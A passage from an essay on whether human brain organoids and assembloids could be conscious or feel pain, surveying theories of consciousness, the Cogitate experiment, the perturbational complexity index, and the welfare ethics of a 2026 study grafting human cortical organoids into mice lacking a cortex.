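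These proposals are ingenious but hard to validate in organoids. We can check a chemical or anatomical measure in an animal against what the animal seeks and avoids, but an organoid gives us nothing to check it against. Cells in a kidney organoid also have telomeres, and if these shortened we would conclude that the cells were under strain, not that the organoid was suffering. Telomere length might therefore indicate how a brain organoid was faring, but only if we already knew that it was sentient. The pleasure circuits are more promising because they bear directly on valence. But *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture* notes that valence involves regions across the whole adult brain, and raises the question of which of them an organoid would need and how closely it would have to resemble them. Organoids also differ from batch to batch,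 so an answer for one might not hold for the next.

Hyun's main concern is that a larger assembloid might remember pain signals and come to dread their return, which would be much worse than a series of unconnected sensations. By that standard DishBrain is a mild case, since its cultures seemed to start over in each session. But if tissue without memory could feel pain at all, each painful moment would still be bad while it lasted.

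## Judging neural tissue by theories of consciousness and by brain measurements

Neurologists already treat patients who show no sign of consciousness but may be conscious. After a severe brain injury, someone may be unresponsive because they have lost awareness or because the damage prevents them from speaking and moving. Doctors sometimes give such a patient a spoken instruction and look for a response in a brain scan, but a patient who cannot hear will fail this test even if conscious. Owen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids*, suggest approaching organoids as neurologists approach these patients, by asking what consciousness requires in the brain and looking for that in the tissue. Organoids are harder to judge because, unlike these patients, they have no history of being conscious.

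Most of the theories below are about consciousness, so tissue that met their conditions might still not be sentient.

### Integrated information

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory (IIT) shortly after 2000. He starts from features he thinks every experience has, such as unity. Someone who watches a sunset while a bird sings has a single experience that contains both. Tononi infers that the physical system behind an experience must also be unified, meaning that dividing it would remove some of the effects its parts have on one another. He calls the degree of this integration Φ (phi).

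Roughly, to find Φ we imagine each way of cutting the system in two and work out how much the cut changes what the system's present state implies about its past and future. Φ is the smallest of these changes. If signals run only from one part, A, to the other part, B, then cutting the connections from B to A changes nothing, because there are none, and Φ is zero. A system therefore needs feedback to have any Φ.

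If signals in the pain-pathway assembloid travelled only from the sensory end to the cortical end, the chain as a whole would have no Φ, however long it was. But the neurons within a single cortical organoid excite and inhibit one another, which is the kind of feedback the theory requires. Under IIT, an ordinary organoid may therefore already have a little experience, and a larger one could have more. Owen and colleagues stress that the arrangement of the neurons matters more than their number. They also point out that the theory allows minimal consciousness in something as simple as a photodiode.

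According to IIT, tissue is in pain if and only if its structure of causes and effects matches the one that goes with pain in a human brain. No one can apply this criterion to an organoid, because nobody knows what that structure is and nobody can calculate Φ for anything but tiny systems. There are about 4 × 10⁹⁰ ways to divide even the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* into two groups.

Kidney cells also affect one another, so IIT cannot rule out in advance that a kidney organoid is conscious. Its supporters have to accept that possibility or hope that only neurons turn out to have enough Φ. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling the theory pseudoscience. That label was too harsh, since a theory with strange consequences can still be true. IIT's supporters don't seem to worry much about small amounts of Φ. In 2020 a speaker from the Allen Institute, where Tononi's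 collaborator Christof Koch worked, told the National Academies that there was no reason to think organoids of that time were conscious "in any meaningful sense".

### The global workspace

In the 1980s Bernard Baars proposed that the brain consists largely of specialised systems that work without awareness, plus a workspace that can hold very little at once. Signals compete to enter the workspace, which broadcasts the winning signal to all the specialised systems. On this theory, the broadcast makes the signal conscious and lets the person talk about it, remember it or act on it. Stanislas Dehaene and others later identified the workspace with long-range neurons that link the front of the cortex to other regions. In their version, the global neuronal workspace theory, a strong enough signal sets off a sudden, self-sustaining spread of activity called ignition.

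A single cortical organoid has no obvious specialised systems, so it has nothing to send signals to a workspace or receive a broadcast from one. The pain-pathway assembloid has different parts, but they form a relay, each passing activity to the next. A larger assembloid might qualify if several parts with different jobs all exchanged signals with a central one. It might not have to be very large, because Owen and colleagues note that a workspace could perhaps consist of just a few units.

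Specialised parts of an organoid would be difficult to recognise. Neuroscientists know that Broca's area is specialised for speech because its activity accompanies speaking. An organoid doesn't speak, see or hear, so researchers could identify its specialised parts only by their resemblance to parts of a real brain.

Dehaene's theory requires a broadcast, in which a particular piece of information reaches systems that do different things with it. Nobody has shown this in an organoid. Wood and colleagues think that organoids already show something like a broadcast, because activity spreads through them in a coordinated way, and that scepticism will become harder to defend as this develops. But neurons that fire together are not necessarily broadcasting anything. In a generalised epileptic seizure, neurons across both halves of the brain fire in step, and the patient loses consciousness.

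### A self and its surroundings

The less well-known temporal circuit hypothesis concerns two networks in the cortex. Brain imaging links one to attending to ourselves, as in daydreaming, and the other to attending to the world, as when a driver reacts to another car cutting in. In a conscious person, activity moves back and forth between them through intermediate states, and a region called the anterior insula regulates the movement. Under anaesthesia, and in people left unconscious by brain injury, activity reaches both networks less often.

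Supporters conclude that consciousness requires a self that is aware of its surroundings. An isolated organoid has no senses to detect its surroundings, and making it bigger would not give it any. They allow that other structures could perform the same functions, so an assembloid with sense organs and some representation of its own state might meet the conditions.

The evidence comes from people losing consciousness, or failing to regain it after an injury, so it tells us more about what a developed human brain needs to be conscious than about the minimum any system needs. If the hypothesis required the adult networks themselves, it would cast doubt on whether newborns are conscious, since these networks are still immature at birth.

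### The midbrain

The first three theories developed mainly from studies of the cortex. Other neuroscientists think the cortex supplies much of the detail of experience, but feeling itself comes from the brainstem, particularly its upper part, the midbrain. Björn Merker argued for this in 2007, partly on the evidence of children born with almost no cortex who still smile, laugh and become distressed. Dolan (2026) reports a more recent argument in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*, that electrical stimulation of the cortex can make people see light or hear sounds but almost never causes pain.

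This is suggestive, but it has two problems. In one large series of patients, about 1.4% of cortical stimulations caused pain, and those sites clustered in and around the insula, which would be odd if the cortex had nothing to do with pain. Pain may also need several cortical areas to be active together, in which case stimulating one spot at a time would seldom produce it.

If the midbrain account is right, a cortical organoid would feel nothing at any size because it is the wrong kind of tissue. Laboratories have also grown midbrain and hypothalamus organoids, which would then be the ones to monitor for sentience, though they have attracted much less ethical attention. Birch bases a precautionary rule for organoids on the midbrain account. The same account makes it easier to believe that fish feel pain, since they have a midbrain but lack the cortex that Key thinks pain needs. However, a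 midbrain organoid, unlike a fish's midbrain, has no body to regulate.

### Contradictory verdicts

The theories disagree most sharply about tissue that laboratories may soon be able to grow.

| Theory | Large cortical organoid without senses | Midbrain organoid | Assembloid with senses and muscles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Conscious if it has enough feedback | Conscious if it has enough feedback | Conscious if it has enough feedback |
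| Global workspace | Not unless it contains a workspace and specialised parts | Very unlikely | Possible |
| Temporal circuit | Not conscious | Not conscious | Possible if it also represents itself |
| Midbrain accounts | Not conscious | Possible | Not unless it includes a working midbrain |

On the midbrain account, a laboratory could avoid creating conscious tissue by growing only cortex. On the temporal circuit hypothesis, it could do so by keeping its organoids isolated from any sensory input. Neither precaution would offer protection if IIT is true.

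The 2025 Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), a report on a meeting of scientists, ethicists and others in California, considers current organoids unlikely to be conscious because they lack the connections between thalamus and cortex that seem essential in mammals. This anatomical test is simpler than applying the theories, but it doesn't work for every case. A cortical organoid lacks these connections, whereas the pain-pathway assembloid has a thalamic part joined to a cortical part. The test also fails for other animals. The same report notes that honeybees are increasingly recognised as potentially sentient, and bees have neither a thalamus nor a cortex.

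### The Cogitate experiment

Scientists ought to settle such disagreements by experiment, and supporters of two of the theories have tried. The Cogitate Consortium (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, brought together supporters of both theories and researchers committed to neither. They agreed in advance on the design, each theory's predictions and how to interpret the results. Leading supporters of each theory, including Tononi, Koch and Dehaene, co-authored the paper (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, 2025).

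The team showed 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. It recorded their brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, with sensors outside the head or, in some epilepsy patients, with electrodes inside the skull.

IIT's supporters expected areas at the back of the cortex to stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible. Some activity there did last that long, but the team found no sustained synchrony. This was a serious failure for IIT because the theory identifies consciousness with the way such areas are connected.

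Workspace supporters expected the front of the cortex to represent whatever the person was conscious of. They also expected it to ignite both when the picture appeared and when it vanished, since the person's experience changes at both moments. The team could tell from activity there whether someone was looking at a face or an object, but not, for instance, which way the face was turned. Ignition was mostly absent when the picture vanished.

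Each theory also got some predictions right, and neither has been ruled out. Supporters of either theory can say they were wrong only about where or when the process happens in an adult brain, not about what the process is. But Wood and colleagues cite the "hot zone" at the back of the cortex when they argue that IIT allows for conscious organoids, and the experiment makes that part of the theory less secure.

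The results are of limited use for judging organoids. Everyone in the experiment was awake and saw the pictures, and the team studied which brain activity goes with seeing a face rather than an object. Even results that clearly favored one theory would not have shown whether tissue that sees nothing can be conscious. Many other experiments do compare seen and unseen pictures, for example by briefly flashing a picture and then masking it with another. Neuroscience News reported in 2026 on a paper arguing that such methods also disrupt the brain's ability to process the picture. If so, these experiments may be measuring information processing rather than consciousness, and theories based on them would be poor guides to whether animals and organoids are conscious.

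The Cogitate team has a second large experiment under way, and Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Alex Lepauvre, one of the Cogitate researchers, noted in Reiriz Martinez (2025), *Rethinking consciousness*, that there are over twenty theories, and said, "We've tested two." Supporters of five theories set out their positions in Mudrik, Boly and colleagues (2025), *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, but it is not clear that the theories are all meant to explain the same thing.

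One response is to spread confidence over several theories. Suppose someone gives IIT a 10% chance of being right, and thinks a cortical organoid is almost certainly conscious if IIT is right and almost certainly not if it is wrong. They should then put the chance that the organoid is conscious at about 10%. But nearly all of that comes from one disputed theory, and the same reasoning would give a photodiode nearly the same chance. Croxford and Bayne (2024), in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, conclude that no single theory has enough support to justify precautions. They ask for a "reasonable suspicion" rather than proof, based on assumptions that experts broadly share, and they think newborn babies and many animals meet that standard.

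### Stimulate, record, compress

Doctors have to assess whether unresponsive patients are conscious before theorists agree on what consciousness is. Marcello Massimini and his colleagues developed a three-step test for these patients called the perturbational complexity index, or PCI. IIT inspired the test, but PCI does not measure Φ, and doctors can use it without believing the theory.

1. **Stimulate.** A magnetic coil held against the head sends a brief pulse into one patch of cortex. The researchers repeat the pulse many times.
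2. **Record.** Electrodes on the scalp pick up the brain's electrical response. Averaging over the pulses removes most of the activity that has nothing to do with them. For each area and each moment, the researchers then write 1 if there is a statistically reliable response and 0 if there isn't, which produces a large grid.
3. **Compress.** A computer program works out how far it can shorten the grid without losing information, much as it would compress a file. After a correction for the overall amount of activity, the result is a score between 0 and 1.

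Short rows of digits illustrate the third step. We can shorten 000000000000 to "twelve zeros" and 010101010101 to "01 six times", but 011010001110 has no comparably short description. If the pulse excites only the patch under the coil, the grid is mostly zeros and compresses well. It also compresses well if the pulse sets off the same wave everywhere, because the rows repeat each other. The score is high only when many areas respond differently from one another. Random noise would also be hard to compress, so the averaging in the second step is important.

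In 2013 the team reported that people scored high when awake and low in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. In a larger 2016 study, Silvia Casarotto, Massimini and their colleagues tested 150 people, including brain-injured patients who could communicate. They counted people as conscious if they were awake, or if they later reported dreaming while asleep or having experiences under the anaesthetic ketamine. A cut-off of 0.31 separated all the conscious cases from the unconscious ones.

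They then tried the cut-off on patients who could not communicate. Of 38 patients who showed slight but definite signs of awareness, 36 scored above it. Nine of 43 patients who showed no such signs also scored above it. Those nine may have been conscious without being able to show it, though there was no independent way to check.

The measure has an impressive record, and it doesn't require the patient to hear, understand or move. That makes it attractive for studying organoids, and Massimini and the philosopher Andrea Lavazza suggested using it on them in 2018.

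### A score from a dish

The coil would be far too large for an organoid, but researchers could stimulate and record through tiny electrodes instead. Massimini and others have already adapted the method to slices of animal cortex. Drugs that shifted the slices from sleep-like activity towards the kind that accompanies wakefulness in a whole brain made their responses more complex. Nobody concluded that the slices had woken up, and it would be absurd to do so.

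The cut-off of 0.31 has no meaning for an organoid because it comes from recordings in people, where electrodes centimetres apart are used to compare activity across large regions of cortex. Electrodes in a dish may be a fraction of a millimetre apart, so they are used to compare activity across small groups of cells. Changing the spacing could change the score for the same tissue.

Researchers could set a new cut-off if they knew of some organoids that were conscious and some that were not. In studies of people, they used reports to tell who was conscious. Croxford and Bayne point out that we have no such benchmark for organoids, and that organoids are too different from humans to assume that the human studies carry over. They worry about both false positives and false negatives.

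In people, a high score is strong evidence of consciousness, because nearly all conscious people have one and unconscious people generally do not. We don't know how strong that evidence would be for tissue in a dish. If organoids could easily produce complex responses without being conscious, a high score might be almost no evidence of consciousness. A low score would be only a little more informative, since nobody knows how much complexity the simplest experience needs.

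Other measurements have the same weakness. A speaker at the National Academies listed ignition, widespread feedback and fast, low-amplitude brain waves among the proposed signatures of consciousness, all of which come from work on brains in bodies. Participants in the 2025 Asilomar Conference suggested comparing organoids with simple animals that are evidently sentient, and tracking sustained rhythms, responses to stimuli and signs that the tissue represents its own internal state. Comparing organoids with animals would at least help with scale. But the evidence that bees feel comes largely from their behavior, so a matching pattern in an organoid would show only a partial resemblance to a bee.

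In November 2026 Lucia Melloni, one of the leaders of Cogitate, and Dehaene proposed an experimental framework for testing organoids, in a special issue of the journal *Neuron*. According to *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen* (Weiler, 2026), Melloni does not think that today's organoids are conscious, but she thinks the technology is developing so quickly that future ones might be, and that scientists should work out how to test them now. It is encouraging that Dehaene, who originated one theory, is working with Melloni, who helped to show where it failed. But any such framework will need a benchmark that does not depend on reports before it can be used to judge whether an organoid is conscious.

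### An organoid without a body

Croxford and Bayne prefer to look for conditions that many theories of consciousness share. They propose two and argue that a *disembodied* organoid, one with no sensory input and no way to act, meets neither.

The first condition is embodiment. Croxford and Bayne defend the view that consciousness depends on a body and an environment. This is milder than the view, held by some philosophers, that experience can extend beyond the brain into the body and the surroundings. Croxford and Bayne don't rely on that view because it would show only that experience *can* extend beyond the brain, not that it must.

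If consciousness requires a body, it might require one now or only in the past. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* (2025) argues that organoids fail either requirement, whereas a brain revived after death might meet the second, because life in a body had already shaped it. If that is right, revived brains should worry us more than organoids.

To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes disconnect most of one half of the cortex but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. In 2025 Michele Colombo, Massimini and colleagues reported that in ten children the disconnected cortex produced slow waves like those of deep sleep while the children were awake. This cortex had far more neurons than any organoid and had developed in a body, yet it still seemed to settle into a state that we associate with unconsciousness, though this doesn't prove that it felt nothing.

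The second condition is representation. Experiences are usually about something. When I see a cup, activity in my brain represents the cup, presumably because activity of that sort is regularly connected with cups and helps me deal with them. A burst of activity in an isolated organoid is not connected with anything outside it and does not help the organoid do anything, so it is hard to say what the burst could represent.

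Whether this also excludes *feeling* depends on what valence is. If pleasure represents something as good, as Carruthers thinks, an organoid that represents nothing cannot have any. The argument is weaker if pleasure is a raw quality of experience. People sometimes feel a dread that doesn't seem to be about anything, and a defender of organoid sentience could say that an organoid might always feel that way.

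Croxford and Bayne exclude assembloids with senses or muscles, and tissue connected to computers or robots, so their argument does not cover DishBrain or organoids with working retina-like cells. It is a good argument about most organoids today, but researchers are making tissue that it does not cover.

### Whether consciousness would develop by itself

Wood and colleagues ask sceptics for a principle that would keep consciousness from appearing in an organoid. They also argue that an organoid builds its own circuits by following a programme it already contains, while scientists only supply nutrients and remove obstacles. If that programme produces consciousness in a fetus, they argue, the organoid probably has the capacity for it too. They limit this claim to unguided organoids and assembloids, because an organoid of a single brain region may lack the integration that some theories require.

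But unguided organoids are a poor example of a programme running to completion. Croxford and Bayne note that the cells in these organoids appear in random places and proportions. One region may develop twice and another not at all. The human genome evolved to produce a brain inside an embryo, with signals from the rest of the body, and without those signals it produces something other than a brain.

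Some brain functions fail to develop without input. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of young kittens for several weeks. When they opened it, the eye was healthy, but the kittens could hardly see with it because the cortex had not developed normally. This shows how a function can fail to appear even though the genes for it are present, which answers the request for a principle. It does not show that consciousness needs input, since the kittens were conscious throughout.

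Wood and colleagues are more convincing when they criticise sceptics who say that organoids will *never* be conscious, because nobody knows enough to rule it out.

### Whether there has to be a subject

Matthew Owen, a philosopher of mind (Undark, 2025), and his colleagues point out that scientists who study consciousness in people assume that someone is there to have the experiences. They can't assume this about an organoid. A tree and a kidney organoid are both alive, but neither has a self. So before we interpret an organoid's activity as a sign of experience, we would have to know whether it is the kind of thing that has a self.

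Owen is surely right that a pain has to be somebody's pain, but it's less clear that we could look for the subject first. If a subject is just whatever has experiences, then finding out whether there is one is the same task as finding out whether the organoid is conscious. If a subject has to be a whole organism, we already know that the organoid isn't one. But suppose surgeons kept a person's brain alive after the rest of the body had died, and the person went on thinking. Most of us would say that the person was still there, even though the brain is not a whole organism.

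### Material and organisation

Many of these disputes stem from a disagreement about whether the substrate matters. Functionalists hold that a mind depends on how a system is organised and what its parts do, not on what they are made of. Their usual argument is to imagine replacing someone's neurons one at a time with chips that send and receive exactly the same signals. The person would speak and behave as before, and it would be strange if their experience faded while they sincerely reported that nothing had changed.

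The workspace theory fits functionalism. Owen and colleagues note that it would allow a computer to be conscious if it had the right kind of broadcast. For a functionalist, then, whether an organoid is conscious depends on what its neurons do, not on whether they are human, and they mostly don't perform the functions that consciousness requires.

IIT is different because it ties consciousness to the physical causes and effects within a system. Koch argues that a computer could imitate a brain perfectly and still have hardly any Φ, because its circuits are not connected the way neurons are. An organoid, by contrast, has real neurons with physical feedback between them.

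Others tie experience to being alive. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that feelings come from the brain's regulation of the body, which keeps conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within the range needed to survive. Someone who agrees can reply to the functionalists that a chip that only passes on signals doesn't do everything a neuron does, since a neuron also keeps itself alive. The reply shows that the thought experiment partly assumes functionalism, but it does not show that keeping oneself alive is necessary for feeling.

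On this view, organoids are an awkward case between animals and computers. They are made of living cells like ours, which gives them a stronger claim to consciousness than a computer has. But they do not regulate a body, with its own temperature and blood sugar, and they depend on an incubator to keep them warm and a technician to change the liquid they grow in.

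## Mice with human cortical tissue

An organoid grafted into a newborn rodent gains a blood supply and a host with senses, muscles and a brainstem. This removes several of the usual reasons for thinking that an organoid cannot feel. It also makes it impossible to judge the tissue on its own, because the tissue is now part of an animal that could probably feel before the operation.

In 2022 Omer Revah, Sergiu Pașca and colleagues at Stanford put human cortical organoids into the brains of newborn rats. Quanta Magazine (2022) reported that the grafts grew and formed working connections with the rats' neurons, and that the human cells responded to signals from the rats' whiskers. The team had made the human neurons sensitive to light and taught the rats to expect water when the light came on. According to The Swaddle, the rats licked the spout when light shone on the graft, so the human neurons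 could influence the rats' behavior. Experts at Stanford had urged Pașca to pay special attention to the animals' pain, according to the New York Times' *Human Brain Cells Grow in Rats, and Feel What the Rats Feel* (2022). According to Stanford Law School, Hank Greely, who assessed the project's ethics for the university, thought existing oversight was adequate but said the issues would need another look as the science developed.

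In the rats, the human neurons had to compete with the animal's own cortex for space and connections. They were at a disadvantage because, by Pașca's estimate, human brain cells develop at least 20 times more slowly than those of a mouse. In a study published in *Nature* on 16 September 2026, Kaganovsky, Pașca and colleagues got around this problem by breeding mice with hardly any cortex of their own.

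### How the team made the mice

*Human brain organoid transplants mesh with mouse brains, forming active neural circuits* (Cottier, 2026) describes how researchers deleted a mouse gene that controls the formation of the cortex and hippocampus. The mice were born with about half the normal brain volume. The researchers called them apallial because the pallium is the part of the brain that includes these two regions.

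When the pups were between 5 and 17 days old, the team placed four human cortical organoids in the empty space in each skull. The organoids were one to two months old and had about 100,000 neurons each. Pups that received them became xenocortical mice. Other apallial mice grew up without grafts, so the team could separate the effects of losing the cortex from those of gaining human tissue.

EconoTimes' *Human Grafts Made Up 91.9% of Engineered Mice's Cortical Tissue* (2026) reports that scans after two months found surviving grafts in 25 of 29 mice. In another 14 mice, the grafts grew 4.7-fold between the second and third months. In a group of seven mice, human tissue made up 91.9% of the cortex by volume after three months.

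That figure is a share of the cortex each mouse had, not of its whole brain, and most of the mouse's own cortex was missing. According to NPR's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026), the team removed some 14 million mouse neurons and added around 4 million human ones. The rest of a mouse's brain has roughly 54 million neurons, so only about 7% of the neurons in a xenocortical mouse are human. The Transmitter's *Is it time to worry about brain chimeras?* had raised the prospect of an animal brain made up largely of human neurons. These mice come close to that only in the cortex. "The most important point is that these are still mice," Pașca said in *Scientists Grew Human Brain Tissue Inside Mice. Here's What Happened* (Starr, 2026).

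The grafts did not form a proper human cortex. They lacked its layers, and even at around six months they resembled the cortex of a fetus halfway through pregnancy. But they produced neurons whose fibres reached as far as the spinal cord, as well as cells resembling von Economo neurons, a long, thin type that no one had seen in an organoid grown only in a dish.

### What the mice could do

The apallial mice moved around surprisingly well. Pașca said that nobody watching them would guess that half their brain volume was missing. Closer testing revealed problems with coordination and memory.

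The team tested memory in a Y-shaped maze, in which a mouse does well if it remembers where it has been. Normal mice and xenocortical mice did better than chance, but apallial mice did not. This alone doesn't show that the grafts helped, because one group can beat chance and another narrowly miss it even when their scores are similar. Pașca also told NPR that the grafted mice got on better with other mice, and that the human cells were "perhaps contributing" to the recovery. His caution was justified, since the researchers say they have not established that the human neurons were necessary or sufficient for any behaviour. A graft could help just by releasing growth factors that benefit the rest of the mouse's brain. Researchers could test whether the human neurons' activity matters by silencing them for a few minutes and seeing whether the mouse's memory gets worse.

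The results on pain are even harder to interpret. Lavazza (2026) reports in *When sentience becomes a moving target* that all three groups withdrew from heat and touch in much the same way. But withdrawal can be a mere reflex. The apallial mice withdrew normally with hardly any cortex, so the test cannot measure whatever the cortex contributes to pain. A human graft might therefore make pain feel worse without changing when the mouse pulls its paw away.

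One result suggests that the grafted mice were worse off. Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, and Anil Seth have pointed out that in a darkened chamber, xenocortical mice spent less time in the centre than either normal or apallial mice, and stood on their hind legs less often than normal mice. Researchers usually treat both as possible signs of anxiety. Standing up takes balance, so the poor coordination of these mice might explain why they did it less. The time in the centre is more worrying, because on this measure the grafted mice were further from normal than mice with no graft at all. In their spontaneous behaviour generally, they fell between the normal and the apallial mice, as we would expect if the graft partly made up for the missing cortex. Something about the graft or the operation seems to have changed them in a way that partial recovery does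 not explain, though it needn't have been distress.

### Whether the graft had joined the mouse's brain

Scimex's *Mice implanted with lab-grown human brain tissue* (2026), a summary for journalists, states that the human cells developed "working connections" to the mouse's brain and spinal cord. Simon Schäfer of the Technical University of Munich disagrees in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice*. He accepts that fibres run from the graft into the mouse's brain and that mouse neurons connect with the graft, but he says the study documents this integration only in the anatomy, not in how the tissue functions. Anatomical connections alone do not prove that signals pass between the graft and the brain.

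Schäfer seems to be right, since the paper leaves open whether electrical activity from the graft reached the mouse's circuits. The 2022 experiment was more convincing on this point because the rats acted on signals from the human cells. Moritz Helmstaedter of the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research goes further and thinks nobody can yet tell whether the hybrid reproduces properties of the human brain or only resembles it superficially. Alysson Muotri, a geneticist in San Diego, expects it will be hard to distinguish what the human neurons do from what the mouse's neurons do.

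The best hint of a working connection comes from an experiment on oxygen shortage, which can cause cerebral palsy when it happens around birth (The Transmitter, *Human brain organoids flourish in emptied mouse cortex*, 2026). The researchers lowered the oxygen over an hour, then kept it at 5%, about a quarter of the normal level, for five hours. Two days later, the mice with grafts walked differently. According to Move the Needle's *Inside the mice growing human brain tissue* (2026), mice without grafts showed no such change, and the human tissue had a pronounced injury response that was not apparent in nearby mouse cortex. Damage to the human tissue may therefore have affected how the mice moved, perhaps by interrupting signals from the graft. But swelling in the injured tissue might also have disturbed the brain next to it.

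Whether the graft exchanges signals with the rest of the brain affects whose experience is at stake. If it does, any feeling it supports is presumably the mouse's, and the mouse's behaviour may give some clue to it. If the graft is active but effectively cut off, it is more like an organoid with an unusually good blood supply. Any experience it had would then belong to a second subject inside the same skull, and we could learn nothing about it by watching the mouse. This possibility is probably remote. The surgically disconnected cortex of children with epilepsy seems to settle into a sleep-like state, though it is far larger than this graft.

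### The six-month limit

The team ended its experiments when the human cells were about six months old. Farahany, an unpaid member of the external ethics board that advised the team, told NPR that the aim was to stop before consciousness or its markers might emerge. According to NPR, this limit came before the cells could form a connection that human development researchers consider a hallmark of consciousness.

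NPR does not name the connection, but it is most likely the one between the thalamus and the cortex. The Asilomar report describes this connection as apparently essential to consciousness in mammals. In a human fetus, pain pathways reach the cortex by about 24 weeks.

If that is the connection, the six-month limit is less safe than it looks. A fetus of that age, about 26 weeks, would already have it, so the limit works only because the graft lags behind a fetus. The Transmitter reports that transplanted human neurons largely keep to their own species' timetable whatever animal they are in, which supports using the cells' age as a guide. But the connection also depends on the thalamus, which in these animals is a mouse's and matures in weeks. In 2022, signals from a rat's whiskers, which also pass through the thalamus, reached the human tissue, although the rat's own cortex may have relayed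 them. Schäfer points out that mouse neurons already connect with the graft, so it is important to find out where those neurons are. A committee that relied on this limit would want someone to check for fibres from the thalamus as well as the graft's age.

Hardly any scientist doubts that an ordinary mouse is conscious, so it is unclear why the possible consciousness of the graft should determine when to stop.

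Philosophers have taken seriously the possibility that a graft could make a mouse's mind more like a human's and so raise its moral status. Erler (2024), for example, considers how researchers should conduct studies that might give a transplanted animal full moral status. Perhaps the team shared this worry, but it would justify a later limit than the one they set. A fetus at 24 weeks has no plans and no idea of itself. The connection may mark the point at which a fetus first experiences anything, but a normal mouse passed the equivalent point long ago.

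Fear of creating a second subject doesn't fit the rule very well either, because linking the graft to the mouse's thalamus would connect it more closely to the rest of the animal, which should make a separate subject less likely.

The rule makes more sense if the apallial mouse has lost consciousness along with its cortex. That would follow from Key's view that pain needs a cortex, and a maturing graft might then make an unfeeling animal feel again. However, *Have we been looking for consciousness in the wrong place?* (Cottier, 2026) describes neuroscientists who think experience originates deep in the brain, in regions that these mice still have. If they are right, the mouse was already sentient before the graft. No one knows which view is correct, so a committee cannot assume that an apallial mouse feels nothing. Lavazza makes the same point about its pain.

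Farahany agrees with the limit but asks whether an animal that is becoming conscious already has different interests or rights. On the sentience view, it does not have them until it can feel. But ending such a study normally means killing the mouse. If the mouse can feel, enforcing the limit prevents any suffering the mature graft might have caused, but also deprives the mouse of the rest of its life.

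The limit still has considerable merit. The team set a definite stopping point in a field where nobody can measure consciousness, and did so in addition to the usual review by an animal-care committee. But it treated possible consciousness in the graft as a reason to end the experiments, and the near-certain sentience of the mice only as a reason to give them painkillers and extra food while the experiments continued. If sentience is what matters, the sentience of the mice should also have been able to stop the study.

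### Suffering that nobody recognises

Ethicists who write about animals with human brain cells have mostly asked whether the cells might make the animals smarter. Lavazza thinks these mice raise a different problem, because the experiment alters both the parts of the brain that may support suffering and the parts that express it. He argues that committees should stop treating sentience as a fixed property of the species, since an animal's sentience might change as the graft matures. He distinguishes three possible outcomes.

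The graft might make the mouse suffer more, though the only result so far that points in this direction is the mouse's avoidance of the centre of the chamber. It might instead make the mouse suffer less, by restoring abilities whose loss was distressing, and Lavazza accepts that not every change would be objectionable. But it would be odd to give the researchers much credit for this, since they had taken those abilities away. A grafted mouse may be better off than an apallial one but still much worse off than a normal mouse.

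A mouse with human cortical tissue might suffer as much as before but no longer show it. We judge a mouse's pain by how it walks, grooms, explores and learns, and the team found differences in coordination, working memory and spontaneous behaviour. A mouse with a poor memory might keep returning to a place where it was hurt, and an observer could easily conclude that it hadn't minded.

The most speculative of Lavazza's possibilities, and the hardest to address, is that the mouse might have experiences that no normal mouse has. The graft is a mass of immature human tissue without layers, so we have no reason to expect anything it added to the mouse's experience to resemble what a mouse's cortex contributes. If the new experience felt bad, we would not know what behaviour to look for.

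In all these cases, researchers may underestimate the harm. Lavazza concludes that they should reassess the animals' welfare repeatedly and be more willing to stop the study as the graft develops. He, Farahany and Seth want monitoring at intervals fixed in advance. They also want oversight committees to be able to change, pause or stop a study if the familiar signs of distress become less reliable.

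### What an oversight committee should check

The committee should begin its review before any mice are bred. In her presentation to the National Academies, *Animal Welfare Considerations with Neural Chimeras and Organoids*, Landi set aside worries about human dignity and concentrated on what researchers owe the animals they alter. She also thought the discussion should extend beyond animal-care committees. The National Academies found strong moral arguments for this research because brain disorders cause so much suffering, provided that researchers protect animal welfare, among other conditions. Weighing the research's potential benefits against animal welfare requires counting all the harm. Lavazza points out that this includes the loss of the cortex itself and the deaths of littermates, since the breeders killed most of the pups with a normal cortex so that they would not compete with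 the apallial ones for food.

Once the mice have grafts, the committee needs better evidence of pain than withdrawal. Asimov Press' *Raising Welfare for Lab Rodents* lists several methods. Researchers can score a mouse's facial expression on the Mouse Grimace Scale, let it choose between plates at different temperatures, or use the place-preference test that Crook adapted for octopuses. The place-preference test is usually the most persuasive of the three, but it could mislead here. The mouse has to remember which chamber brought relief, and these mice grew up without most of the hippocampus. A mouse in pain might fail to return because it had forgotten where it got the drug. The temperature test depends much less on memory, so the committee should ask for it alongside the place-preference test, and for the same tests on apallial and normal mice.

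The proposals for monitoring leave the timetable open. Using the dates from the Stanford study, it might look like this:

| When | What to check | When to pause or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Before breeding | Whether organoids in a dish could answer the question, and the harm to every mouse involved | A dish would do, or the benefits do not justify the harm |
| Before transplantation | Feeding, growth and movement in the apallial pups | The pups do badly despite extra food and later weaning |
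| Two months after transplantation | Pain and anxiety in all three groups, with a scan of the graft | Grafted mice show clearly more distress than apallial ones, and treatment does not relieve it |
| Every two weeks after that | The same tests, plus the graft's activity and any fibres from the thalamus | Signs of distress begin to contradict one another, or the fibres appear |
| When the human cells are six months old | All the results so far | The study ends, unless a new review has already approved an extension |

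Monthly checks would be too infrequent. The grafts can grow nearly fivefold in a month, so a mouse that seemed content at one check would have a very different brain by the next.

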